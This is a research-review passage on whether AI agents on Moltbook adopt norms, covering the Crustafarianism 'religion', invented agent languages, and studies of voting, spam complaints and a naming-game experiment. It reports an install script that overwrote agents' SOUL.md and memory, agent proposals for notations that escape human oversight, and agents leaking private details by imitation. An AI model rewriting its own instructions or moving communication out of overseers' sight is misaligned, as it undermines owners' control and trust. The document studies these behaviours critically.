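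ForkLog quotes an account that the agent's owner, who posts on X as rk, gave the next day. According to rk, the owner gave the agent access to Moltbook, went to sleep and "woke up to 43 prophets". By then, rk said, the agent had designed the faith, written its theology and built its website. rk also called the process "self organizing".

This account may be honest, but it doesn't show what instructions the agent already had. An agent can follow a prompt from the evening before while its owner sleeps. Li takes the founding post's exact numbers and mock-religious language as signs of a human author. That argument is weak because language models easily adopt this style, as the conversations between copies of Claude showed.

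In a later account, *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026), the founder is a different agent called RenBot, which took the title "The Shellbreaker" and called its creation "a practical myth". RenBot's version has five tenets, three shells, three rituals and 32 verses. The accounts could both be right if Memeothy opened the church and RenBot then wrote a scripture for it. RenBot's scripture would be some of the best evidence that another agent took up the religion and added to it, but only if the two agents had different owners.

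### How an agent joined

An agent could join the Church of Molt with one command. The church's page on ClawHub, a public catalogue of add-ons for OpenClaw, gives instructions for installing a package and running a script. The script registers the agent with the church's website, saves a password-like key and submits a verse to the Great Book, the church's scripture. Agents could write their own verse, but this was optional, so the script presumably supplied one otherwise. Once the church's 64 seats were full, new members became "Devout Crustafarians". ClawHub rates the package as suspicious and advises people to review it before installing.

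The page also describes two rituals. In "Say It With Me", one agent invites another to recite the five tenets with it. In the Claw Dance, an agent types out a short performance in which it raises its claws, clicks them three times and pinches the reader awake. The page suggests that new members share the dance with their owners.

Most members seem to have done little after joining, judging by the church's own numbers. ClawHub lists more than 500 members and more than 600 verses. Every member had to submit one verse to join, which leaves only about 100 written afterwards, or fewer if the 500 do not include the 64 prophets. These figures are rounded, but the average seems to have stayed at about one verse per member as the church grew. Hyde found 1,061 adherents on its website, and an advertisement for a related cryptocurrency token mentions more than 1,000 verses.

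Joining could still have had a lasting effect on an agent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the installation command overwrote the agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions containing the church's teachings. The agent might then talk like a believer for months because a script had changed its instructions, not because other members had persuaded it. ClawHub's description of the package mentions only registration, the saved key and the verse, so the package may have changed over time.

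### A religion about losing memory

The five tenets on ClawHub's page fit the technical situation of an OpenClaw agent closely.

| Tenet | The church's gloss | What it matches in an agent's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is Sacred | "preserve what matters" | An instance keeps nothing from earlier sessions except what it or its software saved |
| Question Your Purpose | "service ≠ self-erasure" | The agent's role comes from files that it can edit |
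| Serve Without Subservience | "partnership, not ownership" | The agent works for a person who controls its computer |
| Build Meaningful Artifacts | "leave traces" | Files and posts remain after an instance ends |
| The Molt is Coming | "growth through shedding" | Software compresses old text to make room for new |

RenBot's scripture is even more direct. In its origin story, the agent once lived in "one brittle shell", its context window. When the shell cracked, its identity scattered, until the Claw taught it to "shed what's stale, keep what's true". This fairly describes how an agent summarises a long session and starts a new one from the summary.

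Supporters of the coordination reading can point out that all the agents lose their memory between sessions, so a religion that reminds them to save their notes is useful, and they would have a reason to adopt it and pass it on. Supporters of the role-play reading can reply that a model inventing a machine religion needs a machine's version of death, and memory loss is the obvious choice. The model may also have taken the idea from OpenClaw's default files, which tell an agent that it wakes up fresh each session and persists through its files.

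The tenets are hard to use as evidence of adoption because agents have practical reasons to follow them. An agent that saves its notes may be obeying "Memory is Sacred", but it would probably save them anyway. The Claw Dance is a better marker because it has no use outside the church. If an agent with no creed in its files typed out the dance to greet a stranger, it had very likely learned it from other Crustafarians or their texts.

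In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis argues that agents tend to use human traditions as metaphors for engineering principles rather than as traditions to follow. For example, agents on Moltbook borrowed the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet, and adapted them to check whether software add-ons and memories could be trusted. Crustafarianism fits this description fairly well. Its verses include "Praise the bug report" and "Your tools are your teeth. Sharpen them", and Hyde thought it closer to the self-help speaker Tony Robbins than to the Bible. An agent could find such advice useful, and even repeat it, without adopting the religion.

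The list of tenets was also unstable, though their number seems to have changed less than their content. Hyde gives "the shell is mutable" as one of the religion's beliefs. During Moltbook's first weekend, a message from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called "context is consciousness" a tenet. ClawHub's page lists five tenets, including "Memory is Sacred" but neither of these.

### Who kept it going?

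Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for ideas on Moltbook that spread because the agents that adopted them passed them on. They started with 1.4 million posts, up to 18 March. Removing a spam campaign for a token halved that number, and a keyword search narrowed the rest to about 35,000. A language model then picked out roughly 2,000 posts that were written to be passed on, from only about 400 authors. The researchers then searched for other posts that shared the same links, wording or meaning.

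Most of the apparent movements turned out to be one agent, or a few, posting repeatedly. In one case, accounts shared messages inviting agents to post in the submolt m/askmoltys and to add the same invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably under one person's control, wrote most of these messages. A few agents who read them complied, but the invitation spread no further, and those agents stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

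Crustafarianism was the only partial exception the researchers found. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a while after it slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation command. The church eventually listed over a thousand members, so very few of them can have recruited others by posting the command on Moltbook. Members may have recruited elsewhere, since one of the church's posts urged them to carry the "Clawspel" to Discord, Slack and Twitter. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that the religion was popular among people, so some agents may have joined because their owners had read about it.

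Other religions depended on a single preacher too. An agent called TokhyAgent posted hundreds of invitations to join Emergence, a vaguer faith about agents awakening to consciousness. Scott Alexander, who described both religions on Astral Codex Ten, did not know how these two had got further than the agents' other new faiths, but suspected people had helped.

People had a financial reason to help spread the religion, because anyone who held its token stood to gain from the attention. DEX Screener, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, lists "The official token of the Church of Molt" and cites the religion's coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian. The listing does not show who issued the token or whether rk profited from it. But money had clearly distorted other parts of the agents' site. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than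 the number of active agents, while a token in its name reached a claimed value of $4.35 million.

It is unclear whether anyone still practised Crustafarianism in late 2026. The latest dated count is Hyde's 1,061 adherents, from an article published in June. That figure is probably a running total of everyone who ever joined, so it would not fall when members lost interest. Few new agents were arriving on Moltbook by October, so the church had few potential converts left there.

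### Counting believers

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied a public archive of 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments covering nine days, from 28 January to 5 February. They write that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion in that time. They found 50 religion-related submolts, of which Crustafarianism's was the most notable. Crustafarianism had a theology, a deity called Lorb the Lobster God, and a doctrine of survival through backups of SOUL.md. The table compares their counts with the size of the whole site.

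| What they counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the Crustafarianism submolt | 153 | 137,485 posts | 0.11% |
| Subscribers to it | 51 | 27,269 agents | 0.19% |
| Religion-related submolts | 50 | 3,790 submolts | 1.3% |
| Mentions of religion | 19,988 | 483,065 posts and comments | At most 4.1% |

Crustafarianism, the best-known religion on Moltbook, was a tiny part of the site even in the weeks when it was famous. It accounted for about one post in 900 and one agent in 535, though these figures miss agents that discussed it elsewhere or joined only through its website. Li's keyword search of all posts found a larger share, which peaked at about half a percent.

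Most submolts were barely communities, so the fifty religious ones may not amount to a religious movement. Zhang and colleagues found that 47.3% of submolts went inactive within an hour of their creation. *Let There Be Claws*, which covers a smaller sample of posts, found that 68.6% of submolts had only one agent posting. If the religious submolts were typical, about 24 of the 50 went inactive within an hour and about 34 had only one agent posting.

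The last row of the table comes from a keyword search, which is also how Zhang and colleagues measured the other institutions. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 81,219 of cooperation. But an agent can mention a government without obeying one, and keyword searches can also match unrelated posts. Zhang and colleagues' search for cryptocurrency flagged 55.5% of all posts, largely because "MOLT", the name of a token, is also part of the name Moltbook. Only 35 posts explicitly discussed the token.

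A search for religious words would overstate how many agents on Moltbook adopted a religion, because it would count posts opposing religion along with the sermons. Some agents told the others that religion was a trap and that they should get back to building software. Repetition also inflates the totals, since just over half of the comments were exact copies of others, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

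An agent can use a religion's language fluently without having joined it. In a message to Moltbook written at a person's request, Grok greeted the agents as "moltys", mentioned "Crustafarian blessings" and praised two of the tenets. A keyword search would class Grok as a believer, although it was a visitor writing a friendly note.

*Project Sid* (2024) used a similar measure before Moltbook existed. It simulated agents living in the video game Minecraft, some of them priests of Pastafarianism, the religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. An agent that called the Spaghetti Monster nonsense would therefore count as a direct convert. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall. The experiment did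 show the words spreading as priests and converts carried them from town to town, which the Moltbook totals cannot show.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword counts may be too high or too low, and they leave open whether agents are "genuinely coordinating around shared beliefs or merely reproducing patterns from their training data". Their title refers to an "illusion of sociality" because the agents talked a lot about community but interacted little. Top-level replies made up 88.8% of comments, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. About one agent in seven also showed signs of sharing an owner with others, such as numbered names or identical posts, so the 51 subscribers may not all have joined independently.

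Their claim that the agents that discuss consciousness most interact least is less secure. They sorted agents into four equal groups by how often the agents used words about identity. From the lowest group to the highest, agents had an average of 18.0, 31.1, 35.4 and 22.1 partners. The highest group had 38% fewer partners than the group just below it, but the lowest group had the fewest of all. So it is not clear that talk about the self, religious or otherwise, took the place of contact with other agents.

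### Invented languages

Proposals for new languages were more common than posts about Crustafarianism. Li found that talk of secret languages fell from 0.75% of posts before the outage to 0.48% after it, the smallest fall among the six themes Li tracked. Li could not tell whether people or agents were behind this talk. The search counted agents discussing secret languages, usually in English, rather than agents using them.

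*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent that argued English wasted tokens and was too ambiguous for machines, and proposed a compact notation to replace it. Other agents, including Strykes and Rumi_FoxMiko, began working out how to use the notation. According to the paper, the proposal became a "local consensus standard" within a few exchanges. Some similar proposals also appealed to the idea of agents talking without human oversight.

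This is closer to adoption than a bare announcement, but "standard" is a strong word for a few replies in one conversation. The agents had the proposal in front of them, so they may have just copied its notation. They may also have just been agreeable, since the same paper describes agents on Moltbook falling into "repetitive compliance". Before calling the notation a shared language, we would want to see one of these agents use it the next day, in another thread, with an agent that had not seen the original post.

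According to the paper, agents drop the redundant parts of human language to communicate more efficiently. That could happen among agents that work together for a long time, but agents on Moltbook had little to gain from it. Models already know English from training, whereas each new instance has to read an explanation of an invented notation. Suppose the explanation takes 600 tokens and the notation saves 30 tokens per message. An instance would have to exchange more than 20 messages to save any tokens, and most conversations on Moltbook ended after one reply.

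A single word is much easier to adopt than a whole religion or language. An agent called void watcher coined the pronoun "rek~mi", meaning an "I" that the agent has reconstructed from a summary of an earlier self. The philosopher Lewis, in *Autoreflection*, says that her own use of words like "themselves" for agents is closer to this pronoun than to ordinary English. She has therefore found some use for the word, whether or not other agents have. Its spread would also be easy to trace, because an agent is very unlikely to write "rek~mi" without having seen it somewhere. "Molt" can't be traced this way because it is part of the site's name.

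### What adoption would have looked like

If agents had adopted Crustafarianism, members with different owners would have kept using its language and rituals in unrelated threads for weeks after its main preacher went quiet. Some activity did briefly outlast the preacher, which is a small sign of adoption. Most accounts had time to join the church but were hardly active long enough to practise its religion. In the twelve days that *Let There Be Claws* covers, half of all accounts had less than two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions.

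Members who had adopted the religion would also have corrected one another's mistakes. The list of tenets changed, so an agent that had learned "context is consciousness" should have objected when someone recited a list without it. Members had less opportunity to enforce the limit of 64 prophets. They might have challenged impostors, but the church's software handed out the titles, so the limit could hold without any member caring about it. Whether agents corrected one another over ordinary rules, such as what belonged in a submolt, is a separate question.

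The most convincing evidence would be an agent giving something up for the religion. Running a script and reciting five short lines took almost no effort. An agent that held memory sacred might stop to back up its notes when its owner wanted a quick answer, or argue when the owner told it to delete them. To count as a social norm, this behaviour would also have to depend on what the agent believed other Crustafarians did and expected, not only on a line the installation script had put in SOUL.md.

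Researchers would need records of agents' work to tell whether they adopted any of this, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Alexander found a post in which an agent thanked another for a new workflow and said the advice had changed its habits. He first took it as a good example of Moltbook having a real effect, but then noticed that the agent claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating how to design software, which no agent at the time could have done.

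## Do agents on Moltbook learn norms from one another?

Agents on Moltbook could have learned ordinary norms from one another, such as how to lay out a post or when to object to one, even if few of them kept up an invented religion. Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks reached opposite conclusions about whether this happened. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li and colleagues found that agents barely adapt to one another. *MoltNet* reports that agents converge on the norms of their communities, enforce them in words, and respond strongly to upvotes. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

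### Turning posts into numbers

Both groups used the same small language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the post's meaning. The model's developers trained it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

We can picture each list as an arrow. The usual measure of how alike two texts are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows u and v:

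cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of arrow u. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can average the embeddings of many posts, such as everything one agent wrote, to get one arrow that represents them all.

Li and colleagues analysed 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, up to 8 February. After the first few days, the average of each day's posts barely differed from one day to another, but individual posts remained quite unlike one another. Each post's similarity to the ten posts most like it also stopped rising after about three days, so the site as a whole was not becoming more uniform. Individual agents may still have changed, because changes in different directions can leave the average steady.

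### Do agents change as they keep posting?

To study individuals, Li and colleagues took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and averaged each half. They defined the agent's drift as

D = 1 − cos(early, late)

They also measured whether the agent had moved towards the average of all posts on the site:

ΔS = cos(late, site) − cos(early, site)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. An agent's early average is (1, 0), its late average is (0.8, 0.6), and the site's average is (0.6, 0.8). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The early and late averages have a cosine of 0.8, which gives a drift of 0.2. The agent's cosine with the site rises from 0.6 to 0.96, so ΔS is 0.36. The agent has changed and become much more typical of Moltbook.

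Agents on Moltbook drifted only modestly, and those that posted most drifted least. ΔS centred on zero, meaning that agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. They did not share any other direction of drift either.

Agents that post more may look steadier partly because an average over more posts varies less by chance. An agent with five posts will seem to drift more than one with fifty, even if neither has changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this.

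More seriously, the site's average is the wrong target for most norms. An agent that learned the customs of a philosophy submolt would become more like the other agents there, but might move away from the average of a site full of coding advice and cryptocurrency. Its ΔS would then be negative even though it had learned its community's norms well.

Averages can also hide small customs. Suppose an agent begins to end one post in 20 with "amen". Even if the word noticeably changed that post's embedding, the average of all 20 posts would move only a twentieth as far. The drift test can detect when an agent takes up a new subject, but it could easily miss a newly learned word or ritual.

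### Learning from votes and comments

People often learn what a group likes from how it reacts. To see whether agents do the same, Li and colleagues took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the successful ones. With distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, they calculated

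Δtop = dist(next, top) − dist(current, top)

Δbottom = dist(next, bottom) − dist(current, bottom)

Net Progress = Δbottom − Δtop

For example, suppose an agent's coding tips do well and its poems do badly. The average of its current ten posts is at a distance of 0.3 from both. It then writes more tips, and the average of its next ten posts is 0.2 from the old tips and 0.4 from the old poems. Δtop is −0.1 and Δbottom is 0.1, so Net Progress is 0.2.

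Net Progress can also differ from zero by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. If agents had learned from votes, the real scores should have given higher values than the shuffled ones, but both sets of results centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

This is fairly good evidence that votes did not influence what agents wrote, but agents could learn little from the votes. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.31% of votes on Moltbook were downvotes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of posts had no upvotes. If five of an agent's ten posts are tied at zero, the "worst" three are chosen arbitrarily from those five. Many agents may also never have looked at their scores, since Moltbook's checklist at the time did not even include checking for replies.

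Li and colleagues ran a similar test on comments. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, to see whether the later ones were more like the post it had commented on. They repeated the comparison with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on, in case all the agents were moving towards the same topic. Commenting had no measurable effect. This test and the one on votes gave the same result when they compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings.

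The comment test looks for the influence of one post at a time, but an agent that has already read a hundred posts beginning "TIL" will probably not write differently after the next one. Few agents had posted enough for the test, since it takes 40 posts to fill both windows and the average author in the data had written between seven and eight. Automated spam may also have affected the results. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments, and a script that comments everywhere will not learn from the posts it comments on.

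Agents respond to what they are reading at the time. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) compared comments with the posts they replied to. The average cosine similarity was 0.182, against 0.117 for comments and posts paired at random. The difference is small but very unlikely to be chance, since Ayan used 50,000 pairs of each kind. Agents seem to have written something relevant to the post and then behaved much as they had before.

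### Forty-five questions from a newcomer

Li and colleagues also published 45 posts on Moltbook in the voice of a newcomer, asking for must-read posts, accounts to follow, or a general introduction to the community. They put each kind of question in five submolts, with three different wordings. Only 15 posts received comments. Comments on five of those mentioned an account or a post, and the references were valid in only one case. Li and colleagues took this as further evidence that the community lacked a shared memory.

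The lack of replies is weak evidence for this. A third of the newcomer posts received a comment, but after Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February, only 32% of all posts did. If the researchers posted their questions after that date, their posts received comments at about the normal rate.

The content of the replies is better evidence, but it concerns agents' knowledge of prominent accounts and posts more than their knowledge of norms. An agent can know how to behave in a community without being able to name its most popular posts. A third of the newcomer posts asked about a community's themes, norms and main discussions, yet the researchers judged the replies by whether they referred to real accounts or posts. A reply that correctly explained the local rules without citing any would not have counted.

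### Post formats as norms

*MoltNet* looked for patterns that posts in a community already shared. It took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts by the end of February and grouped each submolt's posts into clusters with similar embeddings. It then used another language model to classify whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster followed a norm. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of the 861 clusters, and 130 of the 189 submolts (69%) had at least one such cluster.

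"Norm" has a much narrower meaning here than in Bicchieri's account. The judge's instructions defined it as a structured format that a community's members consistently use, and gave the example of a marketplace where every post lists an item, its price and its condition. The judge did not have to consider whether agents expected one another to use the format, or whether they would stop using it if others stopped.

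The instructions also required the format to be unique to the community. But the judge saw posts from only one community at a time, so it had to guess what other communities did. It also saw only the most typical posts in each cluster, which were the most likely to look alike.

A format can recur for many reasons other than learning. One prolific agent might have written all ten posts, since the procedure didn't require different authors. Shared instructions or training could also produce a common layout. The 130 submolts show that recognisable patterns were common on Moltbook, but they don't show how those patterns arose.

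### The token-minting protocol

The most common format on Moltbook was MBC-20, a set of commands for creating and collecting cryptocurrency tokens. To mint tokens, or claim newly created units, an agent posts a short line of code containing the protocol's name, the word "mint", the token's name (such as CLAW), and an amount. An indexer, which is software outside Moltbook, reads the post and credits the tokens to the agent's account. If the account is linked to a digital wallet, the tokens can then move to a blockchain, where people can trade them.

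Outside developers created the MBC-20 token protocol, and people had an obvious reason to use it. According to the project's own page (floflo777, *MBC-20*), trades in the first version of the tokens carried a 2% fee, a quarter of which went to the team. Ayan reports that owners set up their agents to take part and that the protocol spread rapidly.

On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents published 356,389 of these posts, which was 96% of everything posted on Moltbook that day. Over the month that *MoltNet* covers, the share was 57%. Ayan found that only 8.2% of minting and similar posts ever received a comment. Zhang and colleagues found the same minting post repeated 2,411 times under 136 agent names, apparently as part of a single operation.

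A hundred thousand agents used exactly the same format because the indexer would have ignored anything else, not because they were following a norm. Similarly, people fill in a bank form correctly whatever others do.

*MoltNet* used the minting posts to check its judge, because a simple program can recognise the code they contain. Nearly all the posts contained the code in clusters whose norm the judge described as minting, compared with almost none in clusters where it described some other norm. This shows that the judge can recognise an exact template, but it is weaker evidence of how well the judge recognises looser patterns in ordinary writing, which matter more for the coordination reading.

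The two groups also treated repetition in opposite ways. Li and colleagues removed every post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. This is a sensible way to deal with spam, but it also removes the most rigid templates, which *MoltNet* counts as its clearest norms.

### Complaints about spam

*MoltNet*'s better evidence for social norms is how agents reacted to the minting. After excluding 29 cryptocurrency submolts, the researchers found 886 posts in the remaining 160 that discussed the minting in ordinary language. Of these, 305 (34%) were complaints, with 217 direct objections and 88 milder ones. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

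Agents also complained about minting in submolts that had received no minting posts. Among submolts where agents discussed the minting, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received such posts and 30 of the 60 that had not. *MoltNet* presents this as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries. A simpler explanation is that the complaining agents had seen the minting elsewhere on the site.

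Simple copying does not explain the complaints well. An agent that only repeated the most common kind of post on the page would have posted minting code, but these agents said that others should stop. By Ayan's figures, only about 10% of the agents that wrote ordinary posts also posted minting code or similar commands, though this may have depended on what their owners had set them up to do.

Training could still explain the complaints, since people often complain about spam on human forums. The complaints were also rare. *MoltNet* contains about 597,000 minting posts, nearly 2,000 for every complaint.

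*MoltNet*'s two findings also concern different behavior, since the judge identified local formats while the complaints were about spam in general. *MoltNet* did not test whether agents objected when someone left the price out of a marketplace post or omitted a required tag. Such objections would have been much better evidence that the formats were norms members expected one another to follow.

A notice like the one in the trial with "husked" could help explain the complaints. If fresh agents read in it that the community welcomes minting, any that are enforcing a local norm should complain less, while any that are only writing the usual response to spam might complain just as often.

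### Did upvotes change agents after all?

The two groups disagree most directly about votes. *MoltNet* measured the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, and fell to about 35% among agents with less. The researchers concluded that success leads agents to post more.

Part of this pattern would appear even if votes had no effect. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, then on average one post, a third of the total, comes after the most upvoted one. For an agent with hundreds of posts, the expected share is close to half. Agents with little karma tend to have written few posts, so we should expect a lower share for them anyway. The 60% share for agents with the most karma is still above half, but this could be because posts from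 the site's busiest early days attracted the most votes and left more time for later posts.

*MoltNet* also reports that upvotes changed what agents wrote. Among 9,214 agents with a public description of their persona, 71% wrote posts that were less like the description after their most upvoted post, and the average cosine similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But in another part of the study, agents' posts and comments became less like their descriptions during their first week whether or not the agents had just received upvotes. Similarity would also fall sharply for an agent whose most upvoted post was its introduction and which then began minting tokens, even if the upvotes had no influence on it.

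Li and colleagues' test deals with these problems better. It shuffles the scores within a window but keeps the posts in order, so any gradual change in an agent's writing would affect the real and shuffled results alike. This makes their finding that agents did not learn from votes the more convincing of the two.

### Warnings about risky instructions

Agents on Moltbook also warned one another about risk. This could be a useful norm, since an agent that runs a stranger's command might damage its owner's computer. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any term on a list that included "run", "must" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did.

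Manik and Wang then sorted the comments by keyword, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. They call this "selective social regulation", although most comments on both kinds of post were neutral.

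A keyword search cannot distinguish "this is risky" from "this is no longer risky". Posts with commands are also more likely to be about software, where a word like "unsafe" comes up often. The comments may not be representative either. Manik and Wang's dataset had about one comment for every seven posts, while Li and colleagues counted more than six per post in the site's first 12 days.

Even if the pattern is real, agents may not have learned it from one another. Developers train assistants to warn people about dangerous commands, so an agent might do this without having seen another agent do it. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether other agents heeded the warnings. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of how well agents protect private information, describes norm enforcement on Moltbook as inconsistent.

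### Sorting or learning?

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether submolts, the communities on Moltbook, differ in style because their members learn to write alike or because similar agents gather in the same places. The second process, called sorting, could give submolts distinct styles even if agents never change.

Sorting can make a group more uniform without any agent changing how it writes. Suppose a submolt has ten agents, five who write like engineers and five who write like poets. Two agents of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6, and two of different kinds have 0.2. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are of the same kind and 25 are mixed, so the average similarity is about 0.38. If four poets leave and four engineers join, 36 pairs are of the same kind and nine are mixed, and the average rises to 0.52.

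The researchers studied 42 submolts with 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents, leaving out the huge catch-all m/general. They calculated the average cosine similarity between posts in the same submolt for each week and fitted a straight line to the results. Similarity rose in 23 submolts, significantly in 12, and fell significantly in eight. On average it rose by 0.004 a week, or about 0.07 over the 18 weeks of the study, though the paper also gives the period as 100 days, which is about 14 weeks. Posts drawn at random from all 42 submolts became slightly less alike over the same period.

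The submolts' vocabularies also became less similar. The researchers compared how often each pair of submolts used the 10,000 most common words, with a measure that is 0 when the two submolts' word frequencies are identical. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.52, and the difference grew for 816 of the 861 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers looked at agents that had been active for at least ten weeks, since these had the most time to learn a community's style. But these agents did not become significantly more alike in any of the submolts that had become more uniform overall.

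New arrivals, by contrast, resembled their communities from the start. Across 21,849 cases, the cosine similarity between a newcomer's first post and its submolt's average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random submolt. Agents whose posts were closer than usual to their submolt's average stayed active slightly longer (3.69 weeks, against 3.40 for the rest) and posted more often (8.1 times a week, against 6.8). The researchers conclude that communities became distinct by attracting and keeping similar agents.

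Votes also favoured typical posts, but only weakly. A post whose cosine similarity to its community's average was 0.1 higher would be expected to score about 3% more. The relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores within each submolt, so it was unlikely to be chance. A preference this small is compatible with the finding that agents do not learn from their scores.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* makes a good case that long-standing members did not gradually change, but its evidence for sorting is weaker. The difference in how long agents stayed was only 0.29 weeks, or about two days. Submolts with a larger share of late arrivals also became uniform more slowly, when we would expect the opposite if well-matched newcomers were driving the process. In m/usdc, which became uniform fastest, only 2% of the agents arrived in the second half of the study.

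Topic also explains part of the result. An agent that posts in m/cybersecurity will write about security, whatever its style. The researchers tried to control for this by dividing each submolt's posts into five topics and looking for convergence within each. Posts became more alike in 103 of 170 cases, but the change was significant in only 27.

The Crustafarianism submolt, one of the 42, was active in every week of the study and outlasted the religion's initial fame. Its 7,211 posts came from only 153 agents, an average of 47 each, which was the highest of any submolt in the sample. The posts did not become significantly more alike, so there is no clear sign that members were developing a more uniform way of writing.

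### Learning within a single visit

The close match between newcomers and their communities could itself result from learning. An agent may read several posts in a submolt before it writes its first one there. Those posts are in its context window, and a language model can pick up their style immediately. In the data, this agent would look as though it had arrived with the community's style.

A person who joins a forum might take months to absorb its customs, and researchers can follow the change. An agent that starts most sessions afresh might adapt within minutes, lose the style when the session ends, and pick it up again from the page on its next visit. Its earlier and later posts would then look equally adapted. Tests that look for gradual change over weeks, like those for drift and for long-standing members, would not detect this adaptation.

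This would also help explain a result about agents' public descriptions. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* hypothesized that an agent's stated interests might account for its match with a submolt, but they explained only 5.6% of the variation. Even among 1,237 agents with uninformative descriptions, the first post was 0.10 closer to the chosen submolt than to a random one. The agents' private instructions might explain the match, as the paper acknowledges, but so might the posts the agents had just read.

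*Got a Secret?* supports the idea that what an agent has just read can be enough to make it follow a norm. It describes agents that followed others in revealing private information and added details about family and personal history that nobody had requested. The researchers conclude that a community's norms can influence agents that have not internalised them.

It is hard to tell from posts alone whether an agent that adapts this quickly is following a norm or only copying the page, but an experiment could at least test whether agents learn from a submolt or choose ones they already match. Researchers could assign identical agents to submolts at random and have half of them write a first post before reading anything there. The agents that read first should fit in much better than the others if agents learn from the page, but only slightly better, if at all, if the match comes from agents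 choosing their submolts.

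## Can agents form conventions by copying one another?

On Moltbook, owners, platform instructions and shared training can all make agents write alike. In a laboratory, researchers can control what each agent sees, so they can test whether a group of agents develops a shared custom by interacting.

### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had AI agents play a naming game that Baronchelli and other researchers had already tried with human volunteers. The groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. This is a coordination problem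 like the one with the two restaurants.

Before each choice, an agent saw a record of its last five games, with its own letter, its partner's letter and the points. The record was empty at first, so the first choice was a guess. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group, and agents earned nothing for group-wide agreement. The researchers shuffled the list of letters every time so that its order could not favour any letter.

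At first, most pairs failed to match, but agents learned quickly from each game. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had just matched (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). Once one letter became slightly more common, more agents encountered it, matched on it and used it again.

With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group eventually chose the same letter. Groups running three of the models reached agreement within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with group size. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

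### A group can have a bias that its members lack

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although all were equally useful. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A. Shared training explains this result well, since individual agents already preferred A before their first game.

Groups can settle on the same convention even when individual agents start with no preference. Choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no record of earlier games picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to an even split to count as a preference. By its third game, it picked M 56.3% of the time. All 40 groups later settled on M.

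The bias came from how agents reacted to their records. An agent that failed twice, first playing M when its partner played Q and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next about 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout the record, agents chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas agents that treated the letters alike would have chosen it about 85% of the time. Repeated games then amplified the difference.

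Testing agents one at a time can therefore be misleading. Isolated agents might show no preference between "husked" and "tided", yet every group of them might settle on "husked" because of a quirk in how the model reacts to what it has seen. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen individual preferences, create new ones or override existing ones. The outcome also depends on group size.

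The evidence for group bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held their conventions. They started with a group whose records contained only one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents needed to make the rest of the group switch letters.

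| Model | Groups that had settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
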